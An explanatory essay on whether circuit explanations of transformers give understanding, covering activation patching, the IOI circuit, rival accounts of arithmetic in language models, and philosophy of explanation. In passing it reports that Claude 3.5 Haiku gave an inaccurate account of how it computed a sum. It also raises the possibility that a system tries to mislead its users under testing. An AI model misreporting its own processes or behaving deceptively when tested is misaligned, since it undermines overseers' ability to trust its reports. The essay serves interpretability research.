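# Do circuit explanations of transformers give understanding, and how can they be validated?

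## What a circuit explanation of a transformer says

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the network's numerical parameters, and nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods from the network's internal computations. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, an account in which a small set of the network's parts, connected in a specified way, produces a particular behaviour on a particular kind of input. Researchers have proposed circuits for copying a repeated sequence, comparing two numbers and choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

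Every circuit explanation combines a localisation, which identifies the parts and connections that matter for a behaviour, with an interpretation. The interpretation is a claim about what those parts compute, in terms a person can follow. Both rely on viewing the transformer as a graph, a view based on the way a transformer adds up its intermediate results.

### From tokens to a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

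In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of this running total as a residual stream, a shared channel that each part of the network takes its input from and adds its output to. A standard layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one, which yields weights that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors from these positions, each multiplied by its weight, and adds a transformed version of the total to the stream. When a head puts most of its weight on a token, researchers say that it attends to that token. The MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

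Because every part only adds to the stream, the final state is a plain sum:

final stream = token and position vectors + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that for a fixed input the rescaling acts almost like multiplication by a constant, so most circuit work leaves it out of the graph.

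The heads and MLP blocks are the components of the graph. An edge runs from one component to another when the second reads a stream that the first has already added to. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an attention head receives edges from everything in earlier layers, an MLP block also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from every component. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, for a total of 156 components. It has 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. The graph by itself explains nothing, because it connects nearly everything to everything later. A circuit is a subset of the graph, offered as a claim that these few components and edges produce one behaviour on one set of inputs.

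Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and researchers would often prefer units with a single meaning. Individual neurons, the separate numbers inside an MLP block, often have several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions (or more complicated shapes) in the space of activations that track a concept and change the model's behaviour accordingly when manipulated. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this in small networks with synthetic data, one of which had to fit five features into two dimensions.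 Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, so few overlap. The drawback is interference when a later part of the network reads a feature. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features, while sparse optimisation can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

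### Patching and ablation

To find out which components matter, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. The main technique is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

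1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the saved clean value. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

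If the patched run moves the model from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component carries information that helps to determine the answer. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is

(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result in full. Repeating the third run for each head or MLP block gives a map of where the answer depends on what.

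The result depends on the choice of prompts, because patching misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version of the same sentence identifies components that handle the language and may miss those that recall the city.

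The direction of patching also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss parts of even a simple mechanism. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the clean one. Suppose that component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply correct inputs. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one correct input, denoising either A or B restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect.

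Ablation replaces a component's contribution with a neutral value. Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult, and researchers use three definitions.

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the usual average value of what they read.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. It deletes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant.
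- Resampling ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, which makes it the same operation as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it to the other two, partly because it tends to leave the network in states closer to those that it reaches in ordinary use.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit explanation of a language model is still an early one, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It explains how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this form from 15 templates and 100 names, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher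 logit 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

A person could do the task by listing the names so far, striking out any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does something very close to this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
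|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", and so also signal where the first "John" stood |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from that name |
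| Name Mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend like the Name Movers, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name when ablation has removed the Name Movers |

They found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards. Ordinary patching was not precise enough for this, because changing one head alters every later component that reads from it. They therefore used a refinement, path patching, which isolates the effect of one head on one chosen receiver. They first run the model on the original sentence and on a counterpart with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then run it on the original again with every head frozen at its original value, except the head under test, which takes its value from the counterpart. The MLP blocks are not frozen, so the change can reach the receiver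 directly or through them, but not through other heads. This run produces the input the receiver would get if only the tested head had changed. A final run gives the receiver that input and lets the rest of the model run normally.

With the logits as receiver, patching the late heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (the first number gives the layer, the second the head) caused a large fall in the logit difference. Patching two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, caused a large rise, so those two normally work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. The first three heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever they attend to. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the part of the head that determines what the head writes, and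 converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

That left open why these Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Where a head attends depends on its queries and keys, so the next receiver was the Name Movers' queries, and path patching picked out four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the researchers patched all four at once, the Name Movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". These S-Inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Random names in the original positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but swapping the positions of the first two names took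 it down to −0.99, which means that the model now favoured "John". With both signals reversed it fell to −3.16. A simple formula fits all six combinations that they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Here the position signal is 1 when original and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 1 when original, 0 when random and −1 when reversed. So the heads mostly transmit a position in the sentence and, to a lesser degree, the name itself.

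The S-Inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so they must get its position elsewhere. Path patching into their values identified four earlier heads, all active at the second "John". Two of them attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it. Corrupting the position signal in these four heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Tracing back one more step, through the keys of the Induction heads, identified the two Previous Token heads. A search through the keys of the S-Inhibition heads added three weaker members to the Duplicate Token and Induction classes.

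To run the circuit alone, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, and detecting that repetition is part of the circuit's task. The circuit alone reached 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

### Localisation and interpretation

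Searching by hand like this is slow, and automated methods now do much of it. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Attribution methods avoid running the model separately for each edge. Edge attribution patching, as Barez and colleagues describe it, multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output measure to estimate the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. This linear approximation can miss interactions between edges. A third approach attaches an adjustable mask to each edge and uses gradient descent to switch off as many edges as possible while preserving the behaviour. It usually finds smaller circuits, though the result can depend on training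 settings such as the learning rate.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the manual and automated procedures for finding circuits. The manual procedure alternates between localising components, interpreting their roles and evaluating the resulting hypothesis. The automated procedure scores edges, selects a subset and evaluates it, but no step assigns a role to any component. The resulting list of edges locates the behaviour, but somebody still has to work out what the listed components compute.

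Newer methods try to close this gap by searching over features. Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method, replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more readable approximation made of sparse features, then graphs how those features influence one another on a single prompt. Other software can add a short description of each feature as a proposed interpretation. But the graph describes the approximation, and the descriptions are hypotheses, so both need to be checked against the original model.

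The IOI work shows why a good localisation does not establish an interpretation. In path patching, removing the information in head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, but this would happen whether the head copied "Mary" or suppressed "John". The evidence for copying comes from the attention weights and a separate test of what the head writes, and it is strong for the Name Movers.

The account of other classes is thinner, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They checked that two of the Duplicate Token heads attend to earlier occurrences of a token in random sequences, but for lack of time they did not test whether the heads' parameters implement a comparison between tokens, or whether the heads copy position information. Induction heads were named in earlier work for continuing repeated patterns, by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". Two of the Induction heads in the IOI circuit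 do this on random sequences. In the IOI task, however, their claimed job is to supply a position, which this behavior does not explain, and the researchers did not investigate how they do it.

Localisation can leave out parts of the computation, and its results depend on the method used. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout their main experiments. In preliminary checks, ablating any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. The 26-head circuit therefore covers only attention heads and depends on MLP computations that nobody had yet described. Zhang and Nanda returned to the IOI task with ordinary activation patching, one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. They corrupted the second "John" in two ways, by swapping in the other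 name and by adding random noise. When they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers with each corruption. Across the measures they tried, the two corruptions also gave different sets of heads, although every head found with either was already in the published circuit.

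## What a mechanism adds to prediction

Anyone who wants to know how GPT-2 small will complete a sentence can run the model. The IOI circuit predicts the output less accurately, since on its own it recovers only 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Any value a circuit explanation adds must therefore come from something other than predicting outputs we can get by running the model.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and it can be correct even if it was made for bad reasons or none. An explanation is an account of why something happens. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a model seen only through its inputs and outputs to an oracle. If such a model recommends a stock, its past successes may be a reason to follow the advice, but they contain no information about the company. Philosophers of science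 disagree about what an explanation must contain besides a correct prediction, and their disagreement applies directly to circuits.

### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the classic view of explanation in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They argued that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. For example, a rod expands when heated because it is metal and all metals expand when heated. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether someone produces the derivation before or after the event.

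Two standard counterexamples show what this leaves out. A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon. We can use this law to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, and the height explains the shadow. We can also use it to derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The second counterexample is a barometer whose reading falls before a storm. We can derive the storm from the reading, but the reading does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A defender of the classic view could reply that the link between barometers and storms is only a regularity and not a law, but this does not answer the flagpole case, where nobody disputes the law.

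The philosopher James Woodward deals with both cases in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under an intervention. On the core definition, as given in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. Activation patching is an intervention in this sense, and a cleaner one than is possible in most sciences, because a researcher can set any activation to any value and repeat the experiment exactly.

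Other philosophers ask for more than a list of causes. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they lead from set-up conditions to a finishing state. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this scheme to an image classifier. The set-up conditions are an input image and a network with its parameters in place, and the finishing state is a probability for each class. In a transformer, the entities would be components, and the activities would include attending to a token and writing to the residual stream.

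Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) distinguishes how-possibly from how-actually accounts. A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually account describes the ones that do. The recipe a person might follow for IOI, striking out the repeated name, is a how-possibly account. Wang and colleagues moved towards a how-actually account when they separated the name signal from the position signal and found that the S-Inhibition heads mainly transmit a position, which the recipe does not include.

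Craver also proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole must change what the part does. Suppose a component writes the same vector on every input. Zero-ablating it might ruin the model's answers, because later components rely on that constant. But the component does the same thing whatever the task, so it fails the second requirement and counts as a background condition, like the battery in a pocket calculator.

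### A table that predicts every output

Suppose somebody runs GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences and stores the logits in a table. The table perfectly predicts the model's output on those sentences. How much it explains depends on which of these views one holds.

On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, a row of the table is too narrow to be a law. But by their standard, a complete trace of the model's arithmetic on one prompt looks like an ideal explanation, because it is a formal proof that the prompt leads to the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation. One exists for every network and every input, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. For GPT-2 small, it would contain more than a hundred million multiplications.

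On Woodward's view, the table gives some causal information, though it is shallow. By comparing rows, a reader can learn that the model would have answered "John" if "Mary" had been the repeated name. The table doesn't show what would have happened if head 9.9 had written something else, or if the sentence had followed a template outside the set. Mechanists hold that the table only redescribes the behaviour. The claim that GPT-2 small itself looks up stored answers would propose a mechanism, but it would be a how-possibly account, and the patching experiments count against it.

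Experiments on an exact copy of a model's weights can show what any intervention would do to the original, but the copy needs explaining as much as the original does. A model trained only to match the original's outputs may compute them differently, so experiments on its internals could mislead people about the original.

The table and the copies lack a description that is true of the model's insides and much shorter than the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that understanding a set of observations involves compressing them into a form from which one could reproduce them or predict new ones. They add that brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Whether a compressed description is true is a separate question from what a person must be able to do with it.

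### From internal differences to untested inputs

The case for circuits as a source of knowledge beyond the test record has three premises.

1. Two systems can agree on every input that anyone has tested and still work differently inside.
2. How a system works inside determines what it does on all other inputs.
3. A true circuit explanation describes how the system works inside.

It follows that a person who has a true circuit explanation knows something about untested inputs that the test results do not contain.

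Millière and Buckner illustrate the opening premise with tests of whether a model can track other people's false beliefs. One researcher found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, performed about as well as nine-year-old children on classic versions. Another found that performance fell sharply after small changes to the tests that did not alter the inference required. The original scores were not enough to tell whether GPT-3 was reasoning about beliefs or recalling familiar patterns.

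In arithmetic, for example, one program might carry digits correctly through every column of a sum, while another fails only when a carry has to pass through all five columns, as in 55555 + 44445. Such cases make up 0.002% of five-digit additions, according to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), so the faulty program would score 99.998%. A random test of 1,000 sums would miss the fault about 98% of the time, and even a test of 100,000 would miss it about one time in seven.

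Two systems can differ inside and still agree on every possible input, for example if one adds the same numbers in the reverse order. In that case, a circuit explanation adds knowledge about what an ablation or further training would do, but not about ordinary outputs. The premise about circuits assumes that the explanation is true for untested inputs. Wang and colleagues tested their account on sentences from 15 templates, and another mechanism might take over on sentences of a different form. Researchers therefore still have to infer that the circuit works the same way on untested inputs. This inference is easier to check than one about outputs alone, because they can look at whether the Name Mover heads still attend to the names in a new kind of sentence, without waiting for a wrong answer.

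A transformer has too many possible inputs for behavioural tests to cover them all. Five-digit addition alone has ten billion cases, and ordinary language has vastly more. This is one reply to a sceptic who objects that more behavioural tests would do as well as a circuit, since any internal difference that matters to outputs will show up on some input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that any behavioural account must either omit large regions of the input space or lump different inputs together, and that either way it is a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs. They add that the problem is worse if a system might be trying to mislead its users, because its behaviour under test would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

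Knowing the mechanism also shows testers where to look. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* works out the algorithm inside a small addition model, and uses it to identify a rare type of sum on which the model does badly and to explain why. A sceptic could fairly reply that anyone who knows how carrying works could have listed long carries as a special case without opening the model. When people already have a full theory of a task, that theory can guide the tests and a circuit adds less, but most of what language models do has no such theory. Behavioural tests are needed either way, to check whether the predicted failure occurs. A mechanism is not always the easiest way to get a prediction, but it may still provide information that a test record lacks.

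### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have put forward three accounts of how language models add small numbers when they answer at once, without writing out any steps.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts had the form "226 - 68 =", with each number small enough to be a single token, and only those the model completed correctly were kept. Activation patching on Llama3-8B identified a circuit made up of a few attention heads and the MLP blocks from the middle of the network onwards. The heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the final position. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. Within the later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the performance.

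Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when one operand is in a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of the right answer (158 in the example), and together they make that logit the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their matching procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from an initial 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts.

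The account explained the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues proposed that wrong answers might come from having too few relevant neurons, but in a sample of 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the second group had more of them on average. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer when the model was wrong. That fits the account, but the difference is small, and saying that the right answer had less support is close to restating that the model didn't choose it.

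*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, describes something that looks much more like a single algorithm. They found that models represent a number a as a point on a helix described by nine numbers, which are a itself and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair gives the position of a hand on a clock. On the clock with period 10, each unit turns the hand by 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which represents 5, the last digit of 15. Other parts of the helix carry information about the number's rough size. In their account, MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later MLP blocks read the answer from it. At some layers, the nine-number helix fitted the model's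 state at the last token better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Both studies include GPT-J, so a difference in models can't fully explain why the two accounts seem to conflict. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the level of description, since the helix compresses the state of a whole layer, while the heuristics describe single neurons. A neuron that responds to even results could be reading the clock with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading the parts of the helix that track size. Nikankin and colleagues themselves say that many of the heuristics rely on periodic features found in earlier work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that an explanation always has a scale of precision, and that the right scale depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

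One disagreement remains after allowing for this. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that they do. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence is that the helix for a + b appears and affects the output. But if a model represents all numbers as helices, any method that arrives at the right answer could produce the helix for that answer, including a large collection of heuristics. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about how the model represents the sum than about how it computes it. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to show how the neurons in the intermediate blocks combine the two inputs, and whether they use the same rule for all numbers.

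The third account comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graphs of how features influence one another show one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, and so a how-possibly account, but it does not match the process the researchers traced. Although the graphs only approximate the model, a split between rough size and last digit is roughly what one would expect from either of the other accounts, and neither of them includes a carried 1.

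### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a general standard for judging accounts like these. It rests on what they call the Explanatory View, the claim that a trained network which generalises to new inputs already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations. If so, researchers can be right or wrong about what that explanation is. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it implies at each layer also match the model's activations there. The lookup table for IOI is perfectly behaviourally faithful but has no intermediate states to compare.

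They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The last column of the table gives one practical test for each condition.

| Condition | Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network and its next-token probabilities, and leaves aside the surrounding software, such as tools or the rule for choosing a token | Change the surrounding software and see whether the explanation still holds as it stands |
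| Ontic | The entities in the explanation really exist in the network | Locate each entity in the activations, alter it and look for an effect on later computation |
| Causal-mechanistic | A continuous chain of causes leads from input to output | Intervene at each step and check that the next one changes as the explanation implies |
| Falsifiable | Some possible result would show that the explanation is wrong | Write down such a result before running the experiment |

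An explanation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This is a causal chain, but the aether does not exist. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms refers to real things but gives no step-by-step process. The IOI circuit explanation refers to real components, and experiments could refute it, but its causal chain has gaps because it relies on MLP blocks that it does not describe. The trigonometric account also has a gap where two helices become one.

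The ontic condition is the hardest to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. They rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on its entities work as expected, it would be a miracle if it were far from the truth. This argument would rule out the lookup table, but it helps less in choosing between rivals that both predict a good deal, as the two accounts of GPT-J do. In a sequel, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they note that earlier researchers had produced two seemingly valid explanations of a single model. They propose comparing such rivals by qualities philosophers have long valued in scientific theories, including simplicity and the power to unify different findings. They report that current methods often neglect both.

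Many researchers use the word "mechanistic" more loosely than this definition allows. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

- a narrow technical one, for research that discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations
- a broad technical one, for any research on a model's internals
- a narrow cultural one, for work by a particular community with roots in AI safety
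- a broad cultural one, for all interpretability research

They trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from methods that highlight important pixels. When his colleagues and their followers turned to language models, others had been analysing those models' neurons, attention and internal representations since at least 2016. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that some of these researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering established methods, while the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka themselves define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand, and their definition does not mention causes.

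The choice of definition matters because the broad technical definition includes methods that only observe a model, and these cannot establish what the model uses. A common example is probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to read some property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Success would show that the ripples carry information about the word, but not that the pond uses it. Some researchers want to reserve "mechanistic" for complete causal pathways from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the original account of induction heads, which does not explain how a model recognises that a pattern is repeating.

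## What it takes for a person to understand a model

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, or learned parameters, which together with its architecture describe the model completely. Reading them at one per second would take about four years and would not tell the reader why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can measure and move any atom. That physicist would still have to work out how a storm forms.

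Writing a model's weights out as one enormous mathematical function doesn't help a person understand it. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the idea that saying a model "only multiplies matrices" settles what mechanisms it contains. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that networks are hard to understand because of their complexity rather than their opacity, since researchers can inspect everything about them. They want a theory that gives up detail for insight, since a fully detailed one would be like a map as big as the world.

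A true explanation can therefore exist without anyone understanding the model. Understanding also takes more than the feeling of having understood. Carl Hempel kept understanding out of his theory of explanation partly because people in his day tied it to a sense of familiarity, which bad explanations can also produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theories as an example. In experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to write out how the devices work.

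### Using, inferring and knowing

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory, meaning one they can use. One test of intelligibility is whether scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

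Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientist as well as the theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that which theories count as intelligible can change over time. A diagram of attention heads may be intelligible to a researcher who has worked with transformers for years but meaningless to a physicist. The conditions in de Regt's account seem too easy to meet. A review of his book objects that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the evidence.

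Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), instead treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the model answered "Mary" can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and infer the answer from the reason and the reason from the answer, both in this case and in similar ones. Someone who has memorised "head 9.9 is a Name Mover" can repeat the explanation but may not know what the model would answer if the sentence repeated "Mary" instead.

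Kareem Khalifa argues in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) that understanding why something happens is knowing an explanation of it, which takes no special ability beyond those involved in knowing. A person's understanding improves as they know more of the relevant explanations and how they fit together, and as their reasons for believing them come closer to those of a scientist who has compared the plausible alternatives.

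Hills and Khalifa disagree about second-hand knowledge. Suppose a parent tells a child that faulty wiring burned the house down. Hills would say that the child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because they cannot apply the reason to other cases. Khalifa can reply that the child understands a little and needs more knowledge, such as how a bad wire starts a fire, to understand better. This disagreement matters less for circuits, because on both views a person who can say what would happen if the heads in a circuit were changed understands more than one who has only memorised a list of them. Questions about such changes can therefore be used to test understanding on either view.

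### Idealisation and the missing 13%

The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the intact model's logit difference and doesn't describe the MLP blocks. Whether someone can understand GPT-2 small through an account with such omissions depends on how true an account must be to give understanding.

Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because science gives us understanding through models, idealisations and distortions. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Grimm (2006) states the challenge more sharply in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, saying that we sometimes understand because an idealisation departs from the truth, not in spite of it. De Regt (2015) goes further than Elgin's argument requires, saying in *Scientific understanding*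 that the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth.

Michael Strevens argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013) that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. His earlier book *Depth* (2008) explains how a correct explanation can contain idealisations. Strevens identifies what made a difference to an event by starting with true statements about causes from which the event follows, then making them as abstract as possible while it still follows. Whatever remains made a difference. An idealisation is a false statement about something that made no difference, so it shows the reader what to ignore. For example, a standard model of gases assumes that molecules never collide with one another. They collide constantly, but in a dilute gas this makes no difference to how pressure varies with volume.

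By Strevens's standard, whether the missing 13% matters depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. A somewhat smaller preference in the same direction may be close enough to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but the circuit leaves out something that matters if the question is why the logit difference averages 3.56. By contrast, the behaviour depends on the MLP blocks, so leaving them undescribed is a gap in the explanation rather than an idealisation. Elgin is more permissive about falsehoods, but she also requires them to be harmless for the purpose at hand. On either view, researchers have to show that what they left out can safely be ignored.

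### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns how a physical device carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes a sum because the customer owes the total. It might represent prices in decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as needed, and it might do this with gears or transistors.

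A computational description of IOI would be that the model outputs the name that occurs only once, because sentences of this kind usually continue that way. An algorithmic description would be that the model detects the repeated name, passes on its position and copies the other name. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the implementation is a set of matrix multiplications on particular hardware, and researchers already know almost everything about it.

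A circuit explanation belongs mainly to the algorithmic level. Its interpretation states the steps, and its localisation ties each step to particular components, which links the algorithm to the implementation. But circuit work can neglect the computational level, because it usually starts with a task the researcher chose, and that task may be only one case of something more general that the model is doing.

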